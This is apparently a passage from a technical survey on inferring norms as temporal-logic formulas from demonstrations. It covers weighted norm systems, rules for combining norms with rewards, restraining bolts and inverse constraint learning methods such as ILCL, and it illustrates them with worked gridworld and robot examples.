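Second, the method extends the finite recording to an infinite sequence by assuming that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording stops. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this is probably false, but assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy the candidate formula would artificially lower the cost. The random continuation also saves work, because the method has already computed its values for the baseline.

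The drawback of looking at states is that people and robots can fail. If p did not occur, the demonstrator may still have done everything possible to bring it about. The action-based objective therefore reconstructs a policy:

1. Find the cheapest interpretation of each recording, as before. This assigns an automaton state to every recorded world state.
2. For each pair of world state and automaton state, collect the actions that the demonstrator took there.
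3. Build a policy that picks with equal probability among those actions. Where the recordings contain no action, it picks among all available ones.
4. Compute this policy's expected violation cost with the update equation, and subtract the random agent's.

The action-based objective uses the transition probabilities to account for what usually follows from the demonstrator's actions, so chance outcomes in the particular recordings affect it less. The two objectives are on different scales because the state-based one is a sum over recordings and the action-based one evaluates a single policy.

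The reconstruction in the third step records whether the demonstrator ever took an action in a state, but not how often. A demonstrator that tried 99 times in some state and rested once would be reconstructed as trying half the time. In a world with two actions, that equals the random baseline, so a single slip can erase the evidence from that state.

A probabilistic method avoids this problem. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also learns a rule without a separate reward. The method takes the transition probabilities, a set of candidate rules and a prior probability for each rule, and it considers only rules that can be checked within a fixed number of steps. It treats satisfying the rule as the demonstrator's only reward and assumes that the demonstrator favors actions with a high long-run value but sometimes errs.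 It then picks the rule for which the prior times the probability of the recordings is highest. One slip in a hundred decisions therefore lowers a rule's probability but doesn't cancel the evidence from the other 99.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia criticize the 2017 method for providing no such probabilities and for running slowly even with two states and two actions. Failed attempts are informative in both approaches, though. In the example that opens the 2019 paper, an agent on a grid heads for a yellow tile and steers around red ones. Wind blows it off course and it never arrives, but its actions still suggest where it was going.

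### Trading fit against length

Long formulas can fit almost any recorded behavior. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore simultaneously minimize a formula's score against random behavior and its length. Length is the number of operators and propositions, so "G p" has length 2 and "G F p" has length 3.

With two quantities, there is usually no single best formula. The method returns the Pareto-efficient ones, meaning that no other formula found in the same run is at least as good in both respects and better in one. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, stresses that these are alternatives, from which a user should choose only one. They are not a set of norms that jointly explain the behavior.

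The choice depends on how much fit a user will give up for brevity. Alternatively, the user can fix the acceptable error in advance, as in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026). The method receives examples of desired and undesired sequences and looks for the shortest LTL formula that separates them with at most a given share of mistakes. It has no MDP and learns no reward.

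Fahim and colleagues' method also allows for faulty recordings. A user specifies that up to k entries in each sequence may be wrong, and the formula has to fit at least one of the possible corrected versions. For example, a recording of two propositions over two steps has four entries, so k = 1 gives five versions: the original and four with one entry changed. They report that their method comes closer to the true formulas than existing learners do when the recordings contain such errors.

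Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas using genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. A run starts with 100 formulas, each stored as a tree of operators and propositions. Over 50 generations, the program swaps branches between trees, changes parts of them at random, and favors the formulas that do best on fit and length. They ran the search 20 times for each objective in two small worlds, which took minutes in one world and hours in the other.

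The search covered only formulas that begin with "always", which excludes the hospital rule, "not inside W permission". If a sequence satisfies "always φ", then so does every part of it that runs from a later step to the end. The hospital rule lacks this property. A sequence in which the robot gets permission and then enters satisfies the rule, but the part that starts when the robot enters does not, because the permission came earlier. No formula of the form "always φ" can therefore express the rule over the same propositions. If designers added a proposition *start* that is true only at the first step, the search could in principle find G (start → (not inside W permission)).

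### SlimChance

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action *notry* always leads to the bad state. The action *try* leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and to the bad state otherwise. The demonstrator acts to satisfy "always good", so it always chooses *try*. Kasenberg and Scheutz recorded three demonstrations of ten actions each. In two of them the demonstrator never reached the good state, and in the third it got there once, after its first action.

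With the state-based objective, the search returned "always false" in 18 of 20 runs and the correct formula in the other two. Both formulas have length 2 and a reported score of −0.314, so the search could not rank one above the other.

This tie is hard to reconcile with the definitions. No behavior can satisfy "always false", so the demonstrator and the random agent should both incur the maximum cost, for a score of 0. At the companion paper's discount factor of 0.99, "always good" should score about −0.85. The tie may therefore be partly due to how the program handled a formula that nothing can satisfy.

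The state-based objective would be unreliable here in any case, because the good score depends on the one lucky visit. A demonstrator that always tries has a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). With three such recordings, "always good" would score about +0.14, which is slightly worse than random behavior, since a random agent reaches the good state 0.15 times in 30 steps on average. "Always false" would then legitimately score better, because the objective ignores the demonstrator's actions, which are the only evidence of its effort.

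Using Fahim and colleagues' approach to treat the failures as recording errors would not help either. Each recording contains eleven states, and the two recordings without a success would need all eleven corrected to satisfy "always good". Allowing that many corrections would make every sequence of eleven states a possible version of every recording, so nothing could be learned. The learner would still need a model of the world in which trying usually fails.

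With the action-based objective, "always good" was Pareto-efficient in all 20 runs. The reconstructed policy always tries, so it reaches the good state in 1% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the random agent. The difference is small, but it persists indefinitely and does not depend on chance events in the recordings.

This success is more modest than it may seem. With one proposition, only three formulas of length 2 begin with "always": "always good", "always true" and "always false". The search had to pick the best of three. And some longer formulas fit better than the true one:

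| Formula | Length | Action-based score | Runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G good | 2 | −0.462 | 20 |
| G (good U (X good)) | 5 | −0.494 | 5 |
| G (good ∨ X good) | 5 | −0.940 | 5 |
| G ((X good) U good) | 5 | −0.940 | 3 |

Under G (good ∨ X good), each visit to the good state saves two steps from removal, the visit itself and one bad step before it. Always trying therefore has about twice the advantage over random behavior that it has under "always good". Selecting by score alone would pick this formula, even though the demonstrator was not following it. The true formula remains among the results only because of the preference for short formulas.

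The search also found G ((X good) ∨ good), which is G (good ∨ X good) with its halves swapped. The two formulas are equivalent, so the difference in the sixth decimal place of their scores can only be numerical error. Genetic programming works on the syntax of formulas and cannot detect that two of them mean the same thing. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a search based on the meaning of formulas might be more efficient.

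### CleaningWorld

In the second world, a robot has to vacuum a room. Vacuuming once removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of battery charge. The robot can dock at a charger, wait there to recharge, and undock. If its battery runs out, it can do nothing more. The demonstrator follows G ((X vacuum) U clean), which requires it to vacuum at every step until the room is clean.

The room starts with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of charge, so the robot cannot finish cleaning without recharging. It vacuums twice, docks, waits, undocks, vacuums twice more, and docks, waits and undocks again. The demonstration ends there, with one unit of dirt still in the room. All three demonstrations are identical because this world is deterministic.

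Kasenberg and Scheutz report these scores, where lower is better:

| Formula | Length | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs in which it was Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G clean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | all |
| G F clean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | all |
| G ((X vacuum) U clean), the intended formula | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | none |
| G ((X clean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 of 20 for each objective |

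"Always clean" does so well, even though every recorded state violates it, because the robot is assumed to act at random after the recording ends. The demonstrator therefore gets credit for having put itself in a favorable position. At the end of the recording, the robot is off its charger with a charge of three and only one unit of dirt to remove, so it has a good chance of finishing even if it acts at random. A robot that acts at random from the start has to remove five units with the same charge and will usually run out of power first.

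The search generated the intended formula but never kept it, because "always eventually clean" is shorter and scores better under either objective. The intended formula requires every step before the room is clean to be followed by vacuuming, so the six recorded steps of docking, waiting and undocking are violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, removing them adds a penalty of about 5.6 per recording. Under "always eventually clean" they carry no penalty, since the room can still become clean later. The intended formula also penalizes the random agent's pauses, which is why the final scores are so close.

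So a simpler formula describes the demonstrator's behavior better than the demonstrator's own formula does. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this arguably the better result, because the shorter formulas, and "always clean" in particular, lead to identical trajectories. The argument works for "always clean", because a robot that minimizes the number of steps in a dirty room, with early steps counting for more, has to clean as soon as it can.

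This approach does not work for "always eventually clean". A robot could sit on its charger for a week before vacuuming and still satisfy that formula. The recordings show a robot that starts at once, but the violation cost of an "eventually" formula is the same for prompt and late behavior. The formula with the better score therefore omits the urgency of the task, which a discounted reward would have captured.

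The choice between the two formulas depends on how heavily the user penalizes length. With the state-based scores, "always eventually clean" fits better than "always clean" by 8.2 but is one symbol longer. A user whose penalty is above 8.2 per symbol will choose "always clean", which preserves the urgency, and a user whose penalty is between about 0.25 and 8.2 will choose "always eventually clean", which does not. Below 0.25, the best choice is G ((X clean) ∨ vacuum), which resembles the intended formula and appeared in only two runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the penalty to the system's designers, who would have to set it without knowing which formula is right.

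### The same behavior as a reward

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function would be enough to explain the demonstrator's behavior in both worlds, with a high reward for the good state in SlimChance and for a clean room in CleaningWorld. They expect that IRL could easily recover these rewards, probably faster than norm inference. They use the two worlds to show that norm inference is feasible and do not claim that it is better than IRL there.

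Minimizing the violation cost of "always p" is the same problem as maximizing the return from a reward fixed at 1 for every step at which p is true. The violation cost is the discounted number of steps at which p is false, so the agent's return under this reward is the maximum possible return, 1/(1 − γ), minus that cost. In the example with violations at steps 1 and 3, the return is 10 − 1.629 = 8.371.

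The equivalence does not hold when a formula needs an automaton with memory, as the hospital rule and the consent norm do. In SlimChance and CleaningWorld, all the demonstrator's decisions depend only on the current state, so these experiments do not show whether the search can find a norm that refers to the past.

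## Weights, and ways to join norms with a reward

An agent's norms sometimes conflict, so that no policy satisfies them all. A planner that maximizes the probability of full compliance then gives every policy a score of zero and cannot choose between them. In their planning paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore give each norm a weight, a positive number that multiplies its violation cost. Weights also allow norms to be compared with a reward on the same scale.

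### A weighted norm system

A weighted norm system is a list of pairs (w₁, φ₁), …, (wₙ, φₙ), each consisting of a weight and a formula. The total cost of a trajectory τ is the weighted sum of its violation costs:

Cost(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Viol(τ, φᵢ)

The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Its product MDP contains one automaton for each norm, and at every step the agent chooses *keep* or *suspend* for each norm separately. It can therefore briefly suspend a cleaning duty while still following a safety norm.

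Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They supplied both the formulas and the weights instead of having the robot learn them. The last column follows from their discount factor of 0.99, which gives a violation that never ends a violation cost of 100.

| Norm | Weight | Cost of violating it forever |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
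| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

In one scenario, broken glass lies in a room that the person enters with probability 0.125 at each step. Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot for one step, which carries a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 for the dirty room and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk of injury, so the robot vacuums it up.

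In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the call is still going on by then with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. If the robot then leaves the glass where it is, the room stays dirty forever, which adds 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up.

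This second decision depends on the discount factor as well as the weights, so a reader can't predict it from the weights alone. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, a room that stays dirty forever carries a penalty of 200, the total rises to about 204, and vacuuming becomes the better choice.

The weights come close to a ranking. One immediate step of damage outweighs a room that is dirty forever, and one certain, immediate injury outweighs permanent damage to the robot. But a one-off risk of injury below 0.5% would count for less than one step of damage. For a strict ranking, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, give each objective a priority as well as a weight. Weights set the trade-offs between objectives of equal priority, but avoiding lower-priority violations, however many, never justifies a higher-priority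 one. In their example, a user sends a robot to buy a watch but gives it too little money. The norm against shoplifting has a higher priority than bringing the watch home, so the robot does not steal it, however large the weight on getting it.

### Learning the weights of given norms

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) presents an algorithm that infers the weights from behavior. It takes the MDP, the norms as LTL formulas, and a set of demonstrations, and outputs one weight for each norm. It involves no reward. As Kasenberg describes it, the algorithm works on the product MDP and compares the policy that the demonstrations suggest with the policy that minimizes the total violation cost under a trial set of weights. It then changes the weights to bring the second policy closer to the first, using gradient descent (small steps in the direction of improvement) and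 fixed-point iteration (repeating a calculation until its result stops changing).

The measure of closeness is relative entropy. In a single state, with πₒ for the observed policy and π_w for the best policy under weights w, it is

D = Σₐ πₒ(a) · ln( πₒ(a) / π_w(a) )

This is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose that in one state, a robot must break one of two norms for one step, either by interrupting a conversation or leaving a spill on the floor. In nine recordings out of ten, it leaves the spill.

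A strictly optimal policy would always pick the lower-cost violation and give the other action a probability of zero, so a single recording of that other action would make the relative entropy infinite. Most small changes in the weights would also leave the policy unchanged, so the gradient would usually be zero and gradient descent could not improve the weights. A workable version needs a softer policy, such as one that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−cost). With equal weights, the relative entropy is then about 0.37. It falls to zero when the weight on interrupting exceeds the weight on leaving the spill by ln 9, or about 2.2.

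The answer also depends on how the learner constructs the observed policy. The 2017 reconstruction ignores how often an action occurred, so it would turn nine out of ten into one half, and the two norms would get equal weights.

Weights can be learned from pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) does this for the weights in a given formula for traffic rules, written in a temporal logic for continuous signals such as speed. It does not learn the formula or a separate reward.

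### Learning the norms and their weights together

Norm inference finds a formula without a weight, and inverse norm conflict resolution needs to be given formulas before it can find their weights. Running the two in sequence is not enough, because norm inference scores each candidate formula as if it were the demonstrator's only motive. Kasenberg points out that the observed behavior may be a compromise between conflicting norms. For example, a robot that divides its time between two duties may seem to follow each one poorly.

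Kasenberg's 2018 student paper lists jointly learning a set of norms and their weights as future work. It is unclear whether the group solved this problem. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little write that the group developed methods for finding an "ideally minimal set of norms" that, with the best weights, reproduces the observed behavior as closely as possible. They cite the 2017 apprenticeship paper, but in that paper Kasenberg and Scheutz infer single formulas and use no norm weights.

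Kasenberg's list of publications, which runs to 2019, contains no paper on the joint method either. A later work could contain it, such as the dissertation listed as expected in 2021. The group's papers up to 2019 support only the two separate steps. Even the joint method that Scheutz and Little describe has no reward, so it would explain behavior by norms alone.

### What fixes the scale of the weights

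If norms are the agent's only concern, multiplying all their weights by the same positive number c multiplies the total cost of every policy by c, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. The vacuum robot would behave identically with a weight of 0.005, 0.025, 1 or 200. At most n − 1 independent ratios between the weights of n norms can therefore be inferred from an optimal agent's behavior. With one norm there is no ratio to infer, so norm inference can do without a weight.

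The softened policy is an exception, because its choices depend on how large the weights are relative to the demonstrator's tendency to err. Doubling both weights in the spill example would double their difference to 4.4, and the robot would leave the spill in about 99% of cases instead of 90%.

Adding a reward fixes the scale even for an optimal agent. If the agent maximizes

J(π) = Return(π) − Σᵢ wᵢ · Viol(π, φᵢ)

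then doubling the weights while leaving the reward alone changes how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a violation. Behavior stays the same only if the reward is doubled too. Each weight now has a unit, which is reward per violated time step. An observer who has to infer the reward as well can still learn only the ratio of the weights to the reward, since IRL cannot determine the reward's overall scale.

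A norm weight and an ordinary penalty are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. In the hospital, a one-off penalty of more than about 2.1 for entering without permission was enough to make the robot ask first. A norm weight above about 0.23 has the same effect because it is multiplied by the violation cost. The robot never leaves the room once it has entered, so the violation continues at every later step and the cost is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

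### Three ways to join norms and a reward

The sum J is only one way to combine the two parts. The literature on norms in MDPs uses three rules:

- Under a hard constraint, the agent maximizes reward among the policies that never violate a norm.
- Under "norms first, reward second", the agent finds the policies with the lowest total violation cost and maximizes reward among those.
- Under a weighted penalty, the agent maximizes J, the return minus the total violation cost.

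Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid that gives norms priority over the reward. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner is compatible with this because it computes which actions minimize the violation cost, and a reward maximizer can then choose among those actions.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a 3 × 3 grid with a goal in each upper corner. Reaching either goal ends the episode. A norm forbids the upper-left corner, whose goal is easier to reach and may have the higher reward. An agent goes to the upper left without the norm and to the upper right with it.

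The payoffs are not specified, so this example assumes that the forbidden goal is worth 10 and the permitted goal 6, with no discounting, and that visiting the forbidden goal counts as one violated step. A hard constraint and putting norms first both send the agent to the permitted goal. With a penalty of w per violated step, the forbidden goal is worth 10 − w, so the agent obeys only if w is above 4.

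Now suppose an obstacle blocks the permitted goal. The agent can go to the forbidden goal or stay away from both and get no reward. Under the first two rules, it stays away. Under the penalty rule, a weight of 5 leaves the forbidden goal worth 5, so the agent goes there and violates the norm. With a weight of 12, that goal is worth −2 and the agent stays away. The two weights produced the same behavior while both goals were open, so an observer cannot tell from recordings of the open grid which weight the agent uses.

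Whether the agent with a weight of 5 is making a mistake depends on the norm. People may expect an agent to cross the grass when there is no other way through, but they would not expect it to injure someone for the same reason. The penalty rule can represent both cases through the size of the weight, whereas the other two rules treat every norm as if no reward could justify breaking it.

### When every option violates a norm

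A hard constraint and a norms-first ordering give the same result as long as the agent can comply. To see how they differ, suppose the norm on the grid covers more cells, including the start. The agent now violates the norm for three steps if it goes to the upper-left goal, two if it goes to the upper-right goal, and ten if it stays put until the episode ends.

No policy satisfies the hard constraint, so the rule provides no answer and the designer has to add a fallback. Norms first selects the route with two violated steps and a payoff of 6. The penalty rule compares 10 − 3w with 6 − 2w, so it selects the same route if w is above 4. This table shows the choices in all three situations:

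| Rule | Both goals open | Permitted goal blocked | Every option violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | upper right | stays away | no solution |
| Norms first | upper right | stays away | upper right |
| Penalty, w = 3 | upper left | upper left | upper left |
| Penalty, w = 5 | upper right | upper left | upper right |
| Penalty, w = 12 | upper right | stays away | upper right |

The empty solution also occurs in practice. Scheutz and Little train an agent in a simulated supermarket under a hard constraint that it learns from demonstrations. In each state, the agent treats an action as obligatory if the demonstrators always took it, permitted if they took it only some of the time, and forbidden if it has not observed them taking it. The designers supply the reward, which the agent uses to choose among the permitted actions.

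For the task of walking to the shopping baskets, 1,000 demonstrations left a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 cells where the agent had to make a decision. From the start of training, the agent completed the task nearly every time without violating a norm. An unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 episodes to become similarly reliable. But Scheutz and Little assume that actions never fail. If one did, the agent could end up in a cell that no demonstrator had visited, where every action counts as forbidden. They suggest the agent could then try actions until it returned to a familiar cell, which amounts to suspending the constraint.

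They also acknowledge that an action they classify as forbidden may just have been a slower route. Their demonstrators had learned from a reward of −1 per step, 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −50 for each norm violation. Some of the learned obligations may therefore reflect the penalty per step instead of a norm.

Some norms apply only after another has been violated. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must keep 10 meters from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. Logicians call this second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. A hard constraint that includes the first rule can no longer be satisfied once the second applies. If each rule has its own weight, the car is penalized for breaking the first but can still avoid a further penalty by following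 the second.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, describes an experiment with ranked norms. An agent in a grid world earns reward by collecting resources. It must also avoid dangerous areas and reach a market before a deadline, and the deadline has the higher rank. The only way out of its starting area leads through danger, so it violates the lower-ranked norm once. Later it could cross a second dangerous area to collect more resources, but it takes the safe path. A penalty rule with a small weight would have allowed the second violation too.

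Putting norms first also has a weakness when outcomes are random. Suppose that walking to the permitted goal carries a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the forbidden one, while staying put carries none. An agent that puts norms first stays put and gives up a payoff of 6 to avoid that risk. With a weight of 12 instead, the expected penalty is only 0.000012, so the agent walks to the goal. When norms come first, the reward only breaks ties between policies with exactly the same violation cost. Such ties can be rare in a random world, and then the reward has almost no influence.

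A hard constraint is even more brittle here, because often no policy has a violation probability of exactly zero. Designers therefore usually set a small limit on expected violations, and Lagrangian training adjusts a penalty weight until the agent stays within that limit.

A large enough weight can make the penalty rule agree with norms first. In a finite MDP, the weight is large enough if it exceeds the largest possible gain in reward divided by the smallest possible difference in violation cost. On the grid with the blocked goal, that is 10 divided by 1. With the one-in-a-million slip, the weight has to be above about 6 million. Neufeld and colleagues' method computes such penalties from the norms and their ranking. If the agent learns an optimal policy, the penalties guarantee that it violates the norms as little as possible, starting with the highest-ranked ones. An earlier version set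 the penalties by trial and error.

### Why rewarding compliance can cause procrastination

Designers might prefer to reward an agent for obeying a norm instead of penalizing violations. For a norm such as "always p", the two are equivalent when every behavior goes on forever. But if an episode ends when the agent finishes its task, the bonus for compliance ends too, so the agent has a reason not to finish.

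A technique called the restraining bolt gives a reinforcement learning agent a bonus reward whenever its behavior satisfies a given temporal logic formula. The AIhub article describes a problem with this, using a norm that requires vehicles to stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the agent earns the bonus on every empty street. It may learn to drive around collecting bonuses instead of reaching its destination. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that in some scenarios the agent will either ignore the norm or procrastinate, whatever the size of the bonus.

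The grid with two goals can reproduce this result. Let both goals be one step away, with a discount factor of 0.9, and replace the penalty with a bonus b for every step on which the agent is not at the forbidden goal. The agent has three options:

| Behavior | Return with bonus b | Return with penalty w |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the forbidden goal | 10 | 10 − w |
| Go to the permitted goal | 6 + b | 6 |
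| Wander forever | 10b | 0 |

No value of the bonus b makes the agent go to the permitted goal. The forbidden goal has the highest return when b is below 1, and wandering has the highest return when b is above 1. The permitted goal has a higher return than the forbidden one only when b is above 4, but by then wandering is worth more than 40. Any penalty above 4, however, makes the agent go to the permitted goal.

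The bonus is equivalent to a reward of b for every step the agent is active and a penalty of b for every step that violates the norm. The penalty discourages violations, as intended, but the reward for activity causes the procrastination. If the bonus continued after the agent reached a goal, the total reward for activity would be the same for all three behaviors. The returns would then be 10 + 9b, 6 + 10b and 10b, and the agent would choose the permitted goal whenever b was above 4, as it does with a penalty.

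Neufeld and colleagues address this by penalizing violations and giving no reward for compliance. Their 2025 method treats each norm as a separate objective, which also lets designers switch individual norms off and on again. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since combined the penalties with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle much larger state spaces. In all this work, designers supply both the norms and the reward, and the agent learns only how to act.

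## Learning norms when the reward is known

An observer who already knows the reward can look for norms where the demonstrator passed up reward. Inferring norms this way is called inverse constraint learning. Researchers in this field call a norm a constraint because it limits reward seeking.

Inverse constraint learning evaluates a candidate norm by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that pursues only the reward, so behavior that the reward already explains is not evidence for a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's norm inference instead compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random.

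### Limits inferred from forgone reward

Suppose the observer in the hospital knows that entering the room has a reward of 10. Under the maximum entropy model, going straight in is about eight times as probable as the detour of asking, returning and entering. If these were the only two routes, the model would predict the detour in about 11% of recordings. A rule that excludes direct entry would leave only the detour, making each recording of it about nine times as probable and a dozen such recordings together hundreds of billions of times as probable.

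A rule against unrewarding behavior gains almost nothing by this measure. For example, if the hospital also forbade robots to drive in circles, the lack of circles in the recordings would not reveal the rule, because a reward-seeking robot would hardly ever drive in circles anyway.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It takes an MDP with its reward and a set of demonstrations, and looks for forbidden states, actions and features. In each round, it adds the ban that excludes the most probable behavior without excluding any demonstration. It stops when another ban would barely improve the fit, because otherwise it would forbid everything the demonstrator happened not to do. In a test on a 9 × 9 grid with a reward for short paths, 100 demonstrations were enough to find forbidden features,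 actions and states. They were not enough to find a ban on moving up and to the left, because the agent was travelling from the left corner to the right one and would hardly ever have made that move. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had learned the reward by ordinary IRL from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it also marked three free cells as forbidden.

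Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* that many sets of bans can explain the same expert's behavior equally well. The right limit can also depend on circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the distance a driver should keep depends on the traffic and the weather. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn a policy from action values that combine expected reward with an assessment of how safe each state is. Their method balances caution against favoring high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps.

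Scobee and Sastry's algorithm is stricter and requires that no demonstration break the rule even once. It also cannot find the hospital rule if the learner sees only *hall*, *desk* and *room*. Every successful recording passes through all three states and contains *ask*, *return* and *enter*, so a ban on any of these states or actions contradicts the recordings. A ban on entering from the hall does too, because the robot enters from there once it has permission. The rule must distinguish the hall before permission from the hall after it. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm might be extended to such rules, since it already tracks the features a trajectory has collected.

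### ILCL: a game between formulas and policies

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) use inverse logic-constraint learning (*ILCL*) to learn history-dependent constraints as temporal logic formulas. The method takes the demonstrations, the reward function, a list of numbers that describe the state, and an environment in which an agent can practice. It does not need the transition probabilities. It outputs a formula and a policy that pursues the reward under that formula. The formula has no weight because the method treats it as a hard constraint.

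The formulas belong to truncated LTL, a variant for finite sequences. Their basic facts are comparisons such as "the distance to the nearest red region is below 0.2", and the method learns the threshold as well as the structure. The logic also includes a release operator, R. The formula p R q requires q to hold up to and including the first step at which p holds, or throughout if p never holds. In the hospital, "permission R not inside" is equivalent to "not inside W permission" because the robot gets permission at the desk, not in the room. ILCL can find this formula because, unlike the 2017 method, it does not require formulas to begin with "always".

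Learning is a game between two players, a design that Cho and colleagues adapted from earlier work on learning shared limits from several tasks. The players alternate:

1. The policy player trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the current formula. It then stores a sample of the agent's trajectories that satisfy the formula.
2. The formula player looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many stored trajectories as possible violate, including those from earlier rounds.

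The score that the formula player maximizes is called fitness:

F(φ) = (share of stored trajectories that violate φ) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies φ, otherwise 0)

In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must reach a goal without entering a red region or entering a blue one before reaching a green one. Suppose the first policy always enters the red region, and the method stores 100 of its trajectories. "Always avoid red" then has a fitness of 1, and it is short, so the search returns it. The next policy avoids red but enters blue before reaching green. After the method stores 100 of these trajectories too, "always avoid red" excludes only half of the 200, and its fitness falls to 0.5. The complete norm excludes all 200 and has a fitness of 1.

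The known reward guides the search by leading the agent to break any part of the norm that the current formula omits, if doing so increases its reward. The resulting trajectories then count against the formula in the next round. If breaking the omitted part doesn't increase the reward, the omission may go unnoticed, as happened with the ban on moving up and to the left in Scobee and Sastry's grid.

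The second factor in the score makes the method very sensitive to mistakes in the demonstrations. A single recording in which the hospital robot entered without permission would reduce the fitness of the correct rule to zero, even if the robot obeyed the rule in a thousand others. With violation costs, the same recording would only make the rule's score somewhat worse.

#### The search over formulas

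The formula player uses a genetic search, like Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, and stores each formula as a tree. It starts with simple formulas built from numbers in the state. Each number gives two comparisons, "below a threshold" and "above a threshold". The player puts *next*, *eventually* or *always* in front of each comparison, and joins pairs of comparisons with *until* or *release*. Using all k numbers in the state would give 6k + 8k² formulas, or 860 for the ten numbers that describe the navigation tasks. To save work, Cho and colleagues use only some of the numbers. They then add more varied formulas by inserting random operators into the simple ones.

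In each generation, the search does the following:

1. For every formula, it looks for the thresholds that give the highest fitness.
2. It subtracts a penalty for size, which is proportional to (n − 2)² for a tree with n nodes, and keeps the best formulas as parents.
3. It produces new formulas by swapping branches between two parents, by replacing or deleting parts of one, or by inserting an operator.

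The penalty is quadratic, so growing a formula from two nodes to four adds 4 units, and growing it from four to six adds 12. The search also shortens formulas with rules such as replacing "always always p" with "always p". It stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every stored trajectory, or after four generations in one task and five in the others. The best formulas so far join the starting population in the next round of the game.

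#### The policy learner

Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns reward and cost to single steps, but the agent has to obey a formula about whole sequences of steps. Cho and colleagues address this mismatch in three ways.

They first convert the formula into an automaton and add its state to the agent's state, as in the product MDP. The agent can then act differently before and after reaching a green region.

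The method also gives every trajectory a cost between 0 and 1, which is zero if the trajectory satisfies the formula. A violation adds a fixed amount α plus an amount that grows with its severity, up to a limit. Severity is the distance by which the trajectory misses the norm. If the norm is to stay at least 0.2 away from red and the agent comes as close as 0.15, the severity is 0.05. With α = 0.5 and a severity limit of 0.1, this trajectory has a cost of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.75. Unlike the violation cost of Kasenberg and Scheutz, which counts violated steps, severity is the same whether the agent stays at 0.15 for one step or ten.

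This cost is known only when the trajectory ends, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which action caused it. The method therefore assigns a cost to each step, equal to the average cost of the stored trajectories that contain the same combination of world state, automaton state and action. If a combination occurs in four trajectories with costs of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, its cost is 0.3. Harmless actions that precede a violation also get some cost at first, but their average falls as they appear in more trajectories without violations.

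Finally, a Lagrange multiplier λ combines reward and cost. The agent maximizes the sum over its steps of

R − λ · (C − d)

where R is the reward, C the spread-out cost and d a small limit. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Cho and colleagues set d lower than the average cost that a single violation would cause in the sampled trajectories, so the limit is meant to exclude violations altogether. In the formula for J, λ would take the place of a norm weight, but it is not an estimate of how much the demonstrator cared about the norm. It is a setting that the training adjusts anew for each formula and environment.

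An agent could still collect reward for most of an episode and satisfy an "eventually" formula only at the last step. Cho and colleagues avoid this by considering only problems in which the high rewards come in accepting automaton states. The hospital reward would not meet this condition if the robot could leave the room, because the robot would get its 10 points for entering with or without permission.

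The game converges in theory, but the formula from the last round is often poor when the number of rounds is limited. ILCL therefore compares the actions each round's policy takes in the demonstrated states with the expert's actions, and returns the formula whose policy comes closest.

### Four simulated tasks and a robot arm

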